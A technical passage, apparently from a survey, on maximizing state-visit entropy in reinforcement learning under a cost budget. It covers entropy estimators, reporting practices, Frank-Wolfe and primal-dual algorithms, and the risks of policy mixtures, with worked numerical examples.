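where the bracket is 1 if run b was in state s and took action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. For episodes without discounting, each visit gets the weight 1/(BT) instead.

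Cutting off a discounted run after T steps loses the weight of the later steps. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the entries add up to only 0.63, and the run must last 459 steps before they reach 0.99.

Small samples also make coverage look worse than it is. If a robot splits its time evenly between two rooms, two independent observations will place it in the same room half the time. The estimated entropy is then zero, and it is correct when the observations differ, so the average estimate is half the true value. The entropy estimated from N equally weighted samples is at most ln N. A hundred samples therefore give at most 4.6 nats, even if the agent covers 10,000 states evenly and its true entropy is 9.2 nats.

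*Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compared a count-based method with a fitted distribution on a related problem, learning from demonstrations. With a batch size of 100, the count-based method did reasonably well on 100 states but much worse than the fitted distribution on 1,000 and 10,000 states.

Unvisited states cause another difficulty. Their estimated share is zero, so their pseudo-reward −ln ρ(s) is infinite. But a policy-gradient update evaluates the pseudo-reward only along the sampled runs, so states that no run has reached do not affect the update, however valuable they would be.

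Counting visits to continuous states requires dividing the state space into a grid of cells. With 36 coordinates and ten intervals for each, the grid has 10³⁶ cells, and almost every sample would fall in a cell that contains no other samples.

### Distances between visited states

The k-nearest-neighbor estimator avoids the grid. Where the agent goes often, samples lie close together, and where it seldom goes they lie far apart. For each sample i, the estimator takes the distance R_i to its k-th nearest neighbor and computes the volume V_i of a ball with that radius. The ball holds k of the N samples, so the density there is roughly k/(NV_i). Averaging the negative logarithm gives the estimate:

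$$\hat H_k = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{k}{N V_i} + \ln k-\Psi(k), \qquad V_i=\frac{\pi^{p/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}\,R_i^{\,p}.$$

Here p is the number of coordinates, π is the constant 3.14…, and Γ and Ψ are the gamma and digamma functions. The term ln k − Ψ(k) corrects a bias and equals 0.577 for k = 1 and 0.130 for k = 4.

Suppose we record four positions of a robot moving along a corridor eight meters long. Position has one coordinate, so the "ball" is an interval of length 2R_i. For k = 1, the entropy estimate is the average of ln(4 · 2R_i) plus 0.577.

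| Positions (meters) | Distance to nearest neighbor | Estimate in meters | Estimate in centimeters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.35 | 7.96 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 5, 7 | 0.1, 0.1, 2, 2 | 1.85 | 6.46 |
| 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | 0.01 each | −1.95 | 2.66 |

The estimates rank the three robots sensibly, but the values are inaccurate. Uniform coverage of the corridor has an entropy of ln 8 = 2.08, well below the 3.35 in the top row. There are only four samples, and the bias correction is meant for random positions, not for positions as regular as these.

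Mutti and colleagues prove that the bias disappears as the number of samples goes to infinity. The number needed in practice depends on p, because halving the typical distance between neighbors takes 2^p times as many samples. That is 4 times as many on a floor plan but about 17 million times as many in the humanoid's 24 dimensions. Their humanoid batches held 10,000 samples. An estimate from such a batch may still rank policies correctly, which is enough for training, but we have little reason to trust its value.

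MEPOL optimizes the nearest-neighbor estimate of entropy, so judging it by that estimate might favor it. Mutti and colleagues therefore also divided the floor into cells and computed entropy from the counts in each cell. For Ant, MEPOL reached 3.67, compared with 1.92 for MaxEnt, the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues, and 1.86 for a random policy. The order was the same for the humanoid. These results support the nearest-neighbor ranking for position on the floor, but not for the humanoid's joint angles.

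The estimator can fail in other ways:

- If more than k samples coincide, some distances are zero and the estimate is minus infinity. This can easily happen when a robot pushes against a wall and stays where it is.
- States in the same run are not independent. A robot that drives ten meters through a five-by-five-meter room in one-centimeter steps leaves 1,000 samples, each one centimeter from the next. With k = 1 the estimate is about −0.6, even if the policy would cover the room evenly over many runs, for an entropy of 3.2. Yang and Spaan found that the estimator behaves well when k and the number of runs are large enough.
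- Euclidean distance has to make sense as a measure of difference. For camera images it does not, and Mutti and colleagues suggest that such domains may need a learned representation.

The choice of k seems to matter less. Mutti and colleagues found that it had little effect in a simple car environment, though Yang and Spaan tuned it by hand.

### Reusing samples from an older policy

Running the robot again after every small change to the policy would be slow. The importance-weighted form of the estimator uses runs from the current policy, with parameters θ, to estimate the entropy of a slightly changed policy with parameters θ′. A state that the new policy is more likely to reach gets more weight. For sample i, reached at step t of its run, the weight is

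$$w_i \;\propto\; \prod_{z=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(a_z\mid s_z)}{\pi_{\theta}(a_z\mid s_z)},$$

and all the weights add up to 1. The environment's transition probabilities cancel from the ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need to know them. If W_i is the total weight of the k nearest neighbors of sample i, the estimate becomes

$$\hat H_k(\theta'\mid\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{W_i}{k}\ln\frac{W_i}{V_i}+\ln k-\Psi(k).$$

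When the two policies are the same, every W_i is k/N and this is the earlier formula.

Suppose the robot in the corridor visited positions 1.0, 1.1, 5 and 7, and a new policy is three times as likely to produce each of the two far positions as each of the near ones. The weights are then 0.125, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.375, and the entropy estimate rises from 1.85 to 2.47 without any new samples.

The weights become unreliable as the policies move apart, because each is a product over many steps. If the new policy is 1 percent more likely to take each action in a 500-step run, the last state's unnormalized weight is about 145. At 5 percent it is about 39 billion, and a handful of samples then decides the whole estimate. MEPOL limits this by estimating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new visits have moved from the old ones, as

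$$\hat D = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{k/N}{W_i},$$

and collecting new runs once it passes a threshold. In the corridor example it is 0.14.

In their published gradient formula, Mutti and colleagues multiply the gradient of each W_i by V_i + ln(W_i/V_i), but the product rule gives 1 + ln(W_i/V_i). The difference matters only when implementing the gradient by hand, because software that differentiates the estimate automatically does not need the formula.

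### Fitting a density

Another approach is to choose a family of probability distributions and find the member that makes the sampled states most likely. Barakat and colleagues do this with a density q over states, and they suggest mixtures of Gaussians for continuous spaces. Wolf and colleagues use 16 components:

$$q(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{16}\alpha_j\,\mathcal N(s;\,m_j,\Sigma_j), \qquad \hat\lambda(s,a)=q(s)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

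The fit uses the weights α_j, centers m_j and covariances Σ_j that maximize the average of ln q(s_i) over the samples. Only the state distribution needs fitting, because the policy is already known.

An explicit density is convenient when the constraint is more complicated than a cost. For example, Wolf and colleagues compute the drift from a reference policy by comparing two fitted densities. A fitted density also gives a pseudo-reward for states that no run has visited.

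That pseudo-reward is accurate only if the fitted density is. If a robot spends its time at the two ends of a corridor, a single Gaussian fitted to its positions has its highest density in the middle, where the robot never goes. The pseudo-reward is then lowest in the place the robot ought to visit. A sixteen-component mixture can handle this case, but it still blurs walls and the edges of hazards. A flexible mixture can also overfit its samples and make coverage look narrower than it is, so it is better to evaluate ln q on held-out samples.

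Barakat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total absolute error of the fitted distribution is at most

$$6\sqrt{\frac{12\,m\,\ln(2\lceil C n\rceil/\delta)}{n}},$$

where m is the number of parameters, n the number of samples and C a constant of the family. The number of states does not appear, which is the advantage over counting. As a numerical guarantee, though, the bound is weak. A 16-component mixture over the cart's four state variables has 239 parameters if the covariances are unrestricted. With the 16,384 steps that Wolf and colleagues collect per update, C = 1 and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 9.2, while two distributions can never differ by more than 2. It drops below 2 only at about 430,000 samples. The theorem also assumes independent samples and a true distribution that belongs to the chosen family.

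In practice, fitting a density has required a lot of data. Mutti and colleagues had to use runs of 50,000 steps rather than 500 to get reliable estimates for MaxEnt on the humanoid. Wolf and colleagues call estimating the occupancy measure the main bottleneck in continuous problems.

### Why entropy values depend on units

The entropy of a distribution over finitely many states is never negative. For continuous states, the estimators above estimate differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral over a density. A density can exceed 1, which makes its negative logarithm negative. For example, a robot that covers half a meter of corridor evenly has a density of 2 per meter and an entropy of ln 0.5 = −0.69. Measured in centimeters, the same coverage has an entropy of ln 50 = 3.91, so a negative value does not indicate failure.

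Multiplying all p coordinates by a factor a adds p ln a to the entropy. PointGoal, one of Yang and Spaan's environments, has 36 state variables. If the entropy covers all of them, doubling their scale adds 36 ln 2, or about 25 nats, without any change in behavior. Entropy values are therefore comparable between methods only within one environment, with the same variables and scaling. A gap between two methods is easier to interpret per coordinate. For example, a gap of 25 nats over 36 coordinates could mean that one agent's visits spread twice as widely along each.

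Rescaling the state coordinates adds the same constant to every policy's entropy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. However, stretching only some coordinates changes which samples are nearest neighbors, and with limited data this can change how the estimator ranks policies. A nonlinear change of coordinates alters the goal. For example, an agent that covers speeds evenly spends half its time above half its top speed. If the designer records kinetic energy instead of speed, an agent that covers energies evenly spends three quarters of its time above half its top speed.

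Some published entropy values are not in nats. Wolf and colleagues report entropies of around 800 for the cart, but a differential entropy of 800 nats would require visits spread over a volume of about 10³⁴⁷. The estimator they describe multiplies the fitted density by its logarithm at the sampled points. Those points already occur in proportion to the density, so the density is counted twice, which may explain the scale. The values can still be used to compare runs within that experiment.

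### Estimating the cost

Expected cost is easier to estimate than entropy, since the average total cost over n sampled episodes is unbiased. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the episode costs divided by √n. With 100 episodes and a standard deviation of 50, the standard error is 5 and a 95 percent interval is about ±10. A policy with a measured mean of 22 may therefore well be over a budget of 25. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take 2,500 episodes. Estimates during training are rougher, and a batch of 20 episodes gives a standard error of about 11. The sample size n counts episodes rather than steps because steps in the same episode are correlated.

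The mean also doesn't show how cost is distributed across episodes. The robot can stay within its average budget and still do all its damage in one episode out of five. Someone who cares about single accidents needs to know the share of episodes whose cost exceeds some harmful level, or the cost of the worst few percent. Even if none of 100 episodes had an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

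### What to report

A final entropy and a final average cost are not enough to judge a method. A reader also needs the following:

- The cost during training, as a total over all episodes. A policy that ends within budget may have done most of its damage while learning, which matters if the training takes place on a real robot.
- The cost of the final policy, measured on new episodes, with its standard error and the share of costly episodes. If the designer picks the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost, that measurement is probably too low, and the policy needs a fresh test.
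- The share of late checkpoints within budget, which shows whether the result depends on when training happened to stop. Any tolerance should be given in physical terms. In Wolf and colleagues' grid world, a tolerance of 0.1 allows 0.2 percent of the time in holes, a hundred times the nominal budget.
- The spread over random seeds, preferably with every run shown. Nine runs that cost 20 and one that costs 70 average 25, but the tenth is unsafe. Shaded bands also differ between papers: Yang and Spaan show one standard deviation over ten runs, whereas Mutti and colleagues show a 95 percent confidence interval over eight.
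- The highest entropy attainable within the budget. In a small finite environment, the convex program gives it exactly. In a continuous one with a budget of zero, the logarithm of the safe region's volume is an upper limit, which the agent may not be able to reach within its horizon.

Without that last figure, readers can't tell whether a policy's entropy is low because its budget is tight or because the policy is poor. In the three-room example, 0.70 nats is the highest entropy an agent can reach with a budget of 0.001 per step, but with a budget of 0.1 it could reach 0.95.

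## Solving it with Frank-Wolfe steps

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, maximizes a concave function over a convex set. At each step it replaces the function with its tangent at the current point, finds the point of the set where the tangent is highest, and moves part of the way there. For state entropy, the slope of the tangent is the pseudo-reward, so finding that highest point is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The new point is a weighted average of two points in the polytope of occupancy measures, so it is also in the polytope.

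### One round of the algorithm

MaxEnt, the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues, keeps a list of policies with weights that add up to 1. At the start of each run the agent draws one policy according to the weights and follows it to the end. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Estimate how often this mixture of policies visits each state.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective at the estimated visits and use it as the reward.
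3. Run a planner, meaning any method that finds a nearly optimal policy for a given reward.
4. Add the new policy to the list with weight η, and multiply all the old weights by 1 − η.

Because the agent keeps following the policy it drew, the mixture's state distribution is the weighted average of its policies' state distributions. Step 4 therefore moves the mixture's distribution in a straight line toward the new policy's distribution.

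Let g_t be the gap between the objective after round t and its maximum. Hazan and colleagues prove that

$$g_{t+1} \le (1-\eta)\,g_t + \eta\,(2\beta\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 + \eta\beta).$$

Here β limits how fast the gradient changes, ε₀ is the error in the estimated visits, and ε₁ is how far the planner's policy falls short of the best. Each round closes a fraction η of the gap and adds a small error. The term with η² is there because the tangent becomes less accurate as the step gets longer. To come within ε of the maximum, they set η = 0.1ε/β, keep the other two errors similarly small, and run the algorithm for

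$$T \ge \frac{10\beta}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{10B}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds, where B bounds the objective and its gradient. The number of states does not appear in this bound.

### Smoothing the entropy near zero

Exact entropy has no finite smoothness constant β. For example, a room that gets 0.1 percent of the visits has a pseudo-reward of 6.9, leaving out the constant −1. A step of size 0.01 toward that room raises its share to 1.1 percent and lowers its pseudo-reward to 4.5, so the linear approximation from before the step greatly overstated the gain.

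Adding a small constant σ to ρ(s) inside the logarithm, as in the zero-budget example, limits the gradient's rate of change to 2/σ. The smoothed entropy differs from the true one by at most |𝒮|σ, where |𝒮| is the number of states. A small σ is accurate but forces the algorithm to take short steps. Hazan and colleagues choose σ = ε/(20|𝒮|), which brings the number of states back into the bound:

$$T \ge \frac{400\,|\mathcal S|}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{10\ln|\mathcal S|}{\varepsilon}.$$

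For three rooms and an error of 0.1 nats, the bound is about 564,000 rounds. Such a small problem needs far fewer, so the bound is useful mainly for how it scales.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent must also collect data. The number of episodes then grows as |𝒮|²|𝒜|/(ε³(1 − γ)²) + |𝒮|³/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, where |𝒜| is the number of actions. Halving the error ε multiplies the second term by 64.

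In their experiments, Hazan and colleagues replaced entropy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the agent's visits, which they expected to encourage even coverage more strongly. As the mixture grew, the simulated robot Ant reached more distinct places on the floor in the same amount of time, averaged over 20 runs. Neither the theory nor the experiments included a cost budget.

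### Putting the budget in the planner

One way to add a budget is to change only step 3. The planner then finds the policy with the highest average pseudo-reward among those whose expected cost is at most d. This is the linear program for an ordinary constrained MDP. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives this program for episodes of fixed length.

If the current mixture and the new policy both cost at most d, so does any weighted average of them. Every mixture during training therefore meets the budget if the first policy does. The designer can find such a policy by using the planner to minimize cost. If the first policy exceeds the budget, each round reduces the excess to at most 1 − η times its previous value.

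The bound on the number of rounds also holds with a budget. The proof uses the optimal policy only once, where it requires the planner's policy to earn at least as much pseudo-reward as the optimal policy, up to ε₁. A constrained planner meets the same condition relative to the best policy within the budget. This directly extends the theorem, which Hazan and colleagues state only for the problem without a budget.

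Suppose an agent in the three-room example divides its time among A, B and C as (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), with a budget of 0.1 per step for time in C. Without the constant, the pseudo-rewards are 0.22, 1.90 and 3.00. C has the highest pseudo-reward, but the agent may spend only 10 percent of its time there, so the planner assigns the rest to B and returns (0, 0.9, 0.1). A step of 0.4 toward that policy gives (0.48, 0.45, 0.07), which raises entropy from 0.613 to 0.898 nats at a cost of 0.07 per step.

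The planner's answer also puts an upper bound on how much entropy is still missing. At the starting point, its policy would earn an average pseudo-reward of 2.007, while the current policy earns 0.613. Entropy lies below its tangent, so no policy within the budget can raise it by more than the difference, 1.394 nats. After the step, the bound falls to 0.087 nats, and the true gap to the optimum is 0.051. A designer can stop when the bound is small enough, without knowing the optimum.

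### Putting the cost in the reward

The other way is to subtract ω times the expected cost from the entropy and keep an ordinary planner. The cost is linear in the visits, so it adds no curvature and β stays the same. The table compares one step of 0.4 from the same starting point, using ω = 1.504, the multiplier at the example's known optimum.

| Version | Reward for A, B, C | Planner returns | Shares after the step | Entropy (nats) | Cost per step |
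|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 0.22, 1.90, 3.00 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.48, 0.09, 0.43) | 0.932 | 0.43 |
| Budget in the planner | 0.22, 1.90, 3.00 | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.48, 0.45, 0.07) | 0.898 | 0.07 |
| Cost in the reward | 0.22, 1.90, 1.49 | (0, 1, 0) | (0.48, 0.49, 0.03) | 0.807 | 0.03 |

With the cost included in the reward, C becomes the room with the highest reward in the next round. The planner returns (0, 0, 1), and another step of 0.4 would raise the agent's time in C to 41.8 percent. Shorter steps make such overshoots smaller, but the method does not rule them out.

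Even at the end of training, the guarantee covers only the entropy minus the cost weighted by ω. In the three rooms, an agent can come within 0.01 nats of the best value of that objective and still spend 14.5 percent of its time in C, nearly 50 percent more than the budget allows. The designer also has to know the right ω beforehand or adjust it during training, as primal-dual methods do.

The constrained planner avoids these problems and also works with a budget of zero, where exact entropy has no finite multiplier. With that budget, it never enters C, however large the smoothed pseudo-reward is there. Its drawback is that each round requires solving a constrained problem. This is easy in a small environment with known transition probabilities, but there a designer can solve the whole convex program directly. In a large environment, each round would need a constrained reinforcement learning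 algorithm, which usually meets its budget only approximately. The mixture exceeds the budget by no more than the largest excess among its policies.

Neither version keeps costs down while the agent learns how its environment works. For unknown environments, the planner of Hazan and colleagues treats a state as maximally rewarding until the agent has tried every action there a set number of times. An agent using it would deliberately and repeatedly enter the workshop with the screws. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* instead re-solves its linear program after every episode with updated estimates of costs and transitions, but a policy that meets the budget under those estimates can exceed it in reality.

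### Which published results cover a budget

*Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Tarbouriech and Lazaric, 2019) studies an agent that must measure a noisy quantity in every state, such as pollution at different sites. Its Frank-Wolfe algorithm uses a constrained planning step, but the constraint is a minimum share of visits to each state rather than a cost budget. This minimum keeps the gradient from changing too fast, as σ does in smoothed entropy. If a cost budget were added, the minimum would use up part of it. In the three rooms, a minimum share of 1 percent uses a tenth of a budget of 0.1, and no policy could satisfy both that minimum and a budget of zero.

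If the agent knows the transition probabilities, the error after t steps provably falls as t^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Frank-Wolfe converges faster when it can use the planner's distribution directly, but here the agent has to follow the planner's policy, and its actual visits only approach that distribution over time. With rounds of fixed length, the gap between the two would never disappear, so each round is longer than the last. In 100 random environments with five states, the measurement error was 31 percent above the best long-run value after 500 steps and 10 percent above it after 1,000. For a policy that chose actions uniformly, the figures were 218 and 104 percent.

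*Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) studies problems where each action produces several outcomes and the goal is to maximize a concave function of their averages. The transition probabilities are unknown, so the algorithm combines Frank-Wolfe gradients with a planner that makes optimistic assumptions about what the agent has not yet learned. This combination is not enough when the agent must pass through states of no value between useful states, because switching policies too often wastes time and switching too rarely leaves the outcomes unbalanced. The algorithm therefore keeps the same policy until the gradient has moved by a set total amount. For smooth objectives, the error after T steps falls as 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

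One of Cheung's applications is a task with an ordinary reward and limits on total resource use. This covers a budget but not state entropy, which is a separate application. A designer could combine the two by treating both state visits and cost as outcomes and penalizing overspending within the concave function. The theorem would then bound the penalized objective, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the cost. The theorem also applies to the average over the whole learning run, so it does not provide a final policy for later use.

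Zahavy and colleagues describe Frank-Wolfe as a game in which one player sets the reward and the other finds the best policy for it. The reward is always the gradient of the objective at the average of all past state visits. They add convex constraints through a Lagrangian, but choosing the Lagrange multiplier in the same way fails, because the best multiplier in hindsight is infinite if the average policy so far is over budget. They suggest changing the multiplier gradually or adding a third player to control it, and leave the analysis of the three-player game to others.

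*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses Frank-Wolfe in an algorithm for constrained MDPs whose objective is an ordinary reward. Frank-Wolfe solves the inner problem of choosing a policy, while an outer Lagrangian method handles the constraints. *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) applies Frank-Wolfe to learning transition probabilities and proves how many samples it needs, though a heuristic based on weighted entropy did better in simulations.

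These works contain guarantees for maximizing state entropy without a budget and for maximizing an ordinary reward within one, but none for a Frank-Wolfe method that maximizes state entropy within a cost budget. In 2025, Milosevic and Scherf still described the theory of the general constrained problem as largely unexplored.

### Faster variants

MaxEnt is slow partly because its step is fixed. In the three-room example, the best step from the start toward (0, 0.9, 0.1) is 0.455, which gives an entropy of 0.902 instead of 0.898. The fully corrective variant that Zahavy and colleagues describe finds the best weights for all the policies collected so far after each call to the planner.

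In the example, the second call to the planner then returns (0.9, 0, 0.1). Equal weights on this policy and the earlier (0, 0.9, 0.1), with no weight on the starting policy, give the exact optimum of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Over a polytope, some variants of this kind converge linearly, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Adding a cost budget leaves a smaller polytope, so these variants still apply, but choosing the weights requires good estimates of each policy's visits.

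Solving the planning problem only partially in each round also saves effort. Zahavy and colleagues show that making a single policy update per round needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, compared with 1/ε³ for finding a nearly optimal policy each time. However, both figures are for rewards from a source with known error bounds, and estimating the visits from new runs in each round would bring the total back to 1/ε³. Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that reusing old runs to learn the transition probabilities would avoid this increase.

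### The trouble with policy mixtures

A mixture can meet an average budget and still be dangerous, because the agent draws one policy per episode and some of those policies may exceed the budget. Suppose one policy moves back and forth between the hall and the kitchen of the four-room flat, and another between the hall and the workshop. Over 100 steps, the first costs 0 and the second costs 50. A mixture with equal weights meets an average budget of 25, but about half of its episodes cost 50.

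A constrained planner would not return the second policy, because each policy it returns must meet the budget on its own. With the cost in the reward, mixtures that include such a policy are normal. In the three-room example, the ordinary planner always returns a policy that spends all its time in one room, so in the mixture that approaches the optimum, the agent spends about one episode in ten entirely in C. With the constrained planner, the two policies in the optimal mixture each visit C on 10 percent of steps.

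Mixtures are also a poor fit for tasks that never restart, as Mutti and colleagues point out, because the agent draws a policy once and never uses the others.

In a finite environment with known transition probabilities, the designer can turn the mixture into one policy with the earlier formula π(a | s) = λ(s, a)/ρ(s). If policy i has weight α_i and spends a share ρ_i(s) of its time in state s, the combined policy is

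$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i(s)}.$$

At each state s, the combined policy weights each policy in proportion to how often that policy brings the agent to s. Solving one system of linear equations per policy gives the shares ρ_i. The combined policy has the same entropy and expected cost as the mixture.

Under the combined policy for the flat, the robot chooses at random between the kitchen and the workshop each time it is in the hall. It makes 50 such choices in a 100-step episode that starts in the hall. The cost still averages 25, but its standard deviation falls from 25 to about 3.5.

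Combining the policies does not always help. If the first policy goes to the kitchen, the second goes to the workshop, and each stays there, the combined policy makes one random choice in the hall and then stays in the room it chose, exactly as the mixture does. Tarbouriech and Lazaric give a similar example with three states in a row, where the policy with the best long-run visits remains at one end for so long that a limited run may never reach the other. They add a heuristic that favors policies that move around faster, at a small loss in long-run performance. A designer who worries about single episodes should therefore measure the spread of costs again after combining the policies.

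The conversion is much harder with neural networks because the formula requires ρ_i(s) for every policy in every state the robot reaches, which means estimating many densities over dozens of variables. One could instead record states and actions from runs of the mixture and train a new network to predict the actions. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result would match the formula. In practice, small errors can carry the robot into states missing from the recordings, so the new policy may differ from the mixture in coverage and cost.

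Mutti and colleagues ran MaxEnt with neural networks and, like the original implementation, drew a new policy from the mixture at every step. They report that keeping one policy for the whole run worked worse. But drawing at every step averages the action probabilities without the factors ρ_i(s), so the guarantee no longer applies. As the small examples of hidden convexity showed, such averaging can lower the entropy and can turn two safe policies into an unsafe one. In their experiments, the mixture's entropy leveled off early at a low value. Both the density estimates and the way of drawing policies may have contributed, so this is weak evidence against Frank-Wolfe steps themselves.

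### Large state spaces with linear structure

A recent result avoids estimating a separate share for every state. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that the transition probabilities have the form

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top} M\,\psi(s'),$$

where φ and ψ are known lists of features and M is an unknown matrix. The agent then needs to learn only M and the average features along its runs, from which it can compute the visits. Instead of Frank-Wolfe steps, the algorithm takes gradient steps on a single policy, with a pseudo-reward that it recomputes each time and a bonus for transitions it has seldom seen.

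If the agent collects new episodes for every update, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. A version that reuses old episodes needs on the order of 1/ε², but its final error includes an extra term that depends on the policy class.

The guarantee is again for a mixture, which picks one of the K policies from training with equal probability. It is stronger than MaxEnt's because the proof bounds the average gap of the individual policies, so at least one of them meets the bound, although the agent would have to evaluate them to find out which. In a Frank-Wolfe mixture, by contrast, each policy may cover just one room.

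Lin and colleagues also use a different entropy objective from the one for even coverage. They compute a smoothed state-action entropy at each time step and add up the results. A robot that always starts in the same room and circles a ring of four rooms clockwise has zero entropy at every step by that measure, although it divides its time evenly among the rooms. They handle safety only by penalizing violations in the objective, so their theorem does not guarantee that the mixture, or any policy in it, stays within a cost budget.

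## Solving it with a price on cost: primal-dual methods

Charging the agent for cost keeps it within budget only if the price is right. In the three-room example, the right price, 1.504 nats per unit of cost, came from the exact solution, which is rarely available for larger problems. Primal-dual methods search for the price ω during training, raising it when the current policy's cost is above the budget and lowering it when the cost is below.

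### A game between the policy and the price

We can describe the search as a game. One player chooses the policy to make the Lagrangian high, and the other chooses the price to make it low:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\omega\ge 0}\; H(\rho_\pi)-\omega\,\big(\bar c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where c̄(π) is the policy's expected cost per step. Against a policy that exceeds the budget, the price player can raise ω without limit, so the payoff has no lower bound. Against a policy within budget, the price player can do no better than ω = 0, which leaves the entropy alone. The policy player's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest entropy within the budget. Under Slater's condition the game has a saddle point, where neither player gains by moving alone. In the three rooms, it is the distribution (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) with a price of 1.504.

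Zahavy and colleagues turn the objective itself into a game too, using Fenchel duality, which writes a concave function as the lowest of its tangents. For entropy this gives

$$H(\rho)=\min_q\,\sum_s\rho(s)\,\big(-\ln q(s)\big),$$

where q is any distribution over states. The second player forecasts where the agent will go, and the agent earns more in states to which the forecast gives a low probability. If the forecast is one third for each room, an agent with visits (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) earns 1.099 on average. The best forecast equals the actual visits and brings this down to 0.949, the agent's entropy.

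With the budget included, one player chooses the policy against both a forecast and a price:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{q,\;\omega\ge0}\;\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\big[-\ln q(s)-\omega\,c(s)\big]+\omega d.$$

For a fixed q and ω, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Frank-Wolfe methods set q to the average of all past visits. The primal-dual method PDPG sets q to the current policy's visits, so only the price ω is left to adjust.

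### One round of PDPG

*Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* introduced PDPG, which takes one gradient step on the policy parameters θ and one on the price:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,\omega_t),\qquad \omega_{t+1}=\operatorname{proj}_{[0,\,C_0]}\big[\omega_t+\eta\,(\bar c(\theta_t)-d)\big].$$

The projection resets a negative price to zero and a price above the cap C₀ to C₀. With sampled data, a round has four steps:

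1. Run the current policy and estimate how often it visits each state.
2. Compute the pseudo-reward −ln ρ(s) − 1 − ωc(s) from the estimated visits and the current price.
3. Take a policy-gradient step, which makes an action more likely when a high pseudo-reward follows it.
4. Multiply the excess cost by η, add it to the price, and apply the projection.

The cap is C₀ = 1 + (M − H₀)/ξ, where M is an upper bound on entropy and H₀ is the entropy of a known policy that stays under budget by ξ. For the three rooms, M is ln 3, and the policy that avoids C has entropy ln 2 and stays under budget by 0.1, so the cap is 5.05, well above the true multiplier. Without the extra 1, the proof would not bound the violation separately from the entropy.

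The 2022 theorems assume exact gradients. The extended version by Ying and colleagues adds VR-PDPG, which samples a single run per update. One run gives a noisy estimate of the visits, so VR-PDPG combines it with the previous estimate:

$$\lambda_t=\hat\lambda(\tau_t)+(1-\alpha_t)\big[\lambda_{t-1}-w_t\,\hat\lambda(\tau_t)\big].$$

Here λ̂(τ_t) contains the visits in the new run, and the importance weight w_t is the probability of that run's actions under the previous policy divided by their probability under the current one. If the policy has not changed, w_t is 1 and the formula is a running average. Otherwise, the formula also corrects the old estimate for the change in policy. Suppose the agent spends 12 percent of its time in C under the old estimate and 20 percent in the new run, and α_t is 0.1. The new estimate is 12.8 percent with a weight of 1. It rises to 13.7 percent with a weight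 of 0.95, because the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce such a run.

VR-PDPG averages the policy gradient in the same way. It also gives every policy step the same length, which stops the importance weights from growing too large.

The formula can give a negative estimate of a state's share, which is a problem for entropy because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. For example, the estimate is negative if no earlier run reached the state, the new run has a weight of 1.2 and α_t is 0.1. An implementation would therefore have to clip the estimate.

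### Assumptions and rates

With exact gradients, the optimality gap and the constraint violation, each averaged over all T policies, fall as T^(−1/3) after T updates, or as T^(−1/2) if the objective is strongly concave in the occupancy measure. The 2025 journal version by Ying and colleagues keeps these rates and adds an analysis with sampled data, where both averages fall as T^(−1/4) with or without strong concavity. Halving the error takes 8 times as many updates with exact gradients, or 4 times as many if the objective is also strongly concave. With sampled data, it takes 16 times as many. Each sampled run takes ½ log T/log(1/γ) steps, or 458 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 updates.

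The proof uses hidden convexity. From the current policy's occupancy measure, take a fraction κ of the straight path to the optimal one. By concavity, the Lagrangian gap there is at most 1 − κ times the current gap. A gradient step does nearly as well, apart from errors due to curvature and to the change in price. Summing over the updates bounds the average gap by

$$\frac{a_1}{\kappa T}+a_2\,\kappa+\frac{a_3\,\eta}{\kappa},$$

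where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are constants. Bounding the violation separately adds a term proportional to 1/(ηT). With κ = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3), no term is larger than order T^(−1/3). Strong concavity removes the middle term, so κ can stay constant and η can be T^(−1/2). General results for games that are not concave in the policy would give only a stationary point, at the slower rate of T^(−1/6).

The theorems assume Slater's condition and that the objective and constraint have bounded, smoothly changing gradients. Ying and colleagues list safe state-entropy maximization as an application, but the gradient of exact entropy is unbounded as a state's probability approaches zero, so the theorems apply only after smoothing. The faster rate also requires strong concavity in the occupancy measure, which smoothed state entropy does not have because different occupancy measures can share a state distribution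 and therefore have the same entropy. The faster rate does apply to smoothed state-action entropy, which is strongly concave.

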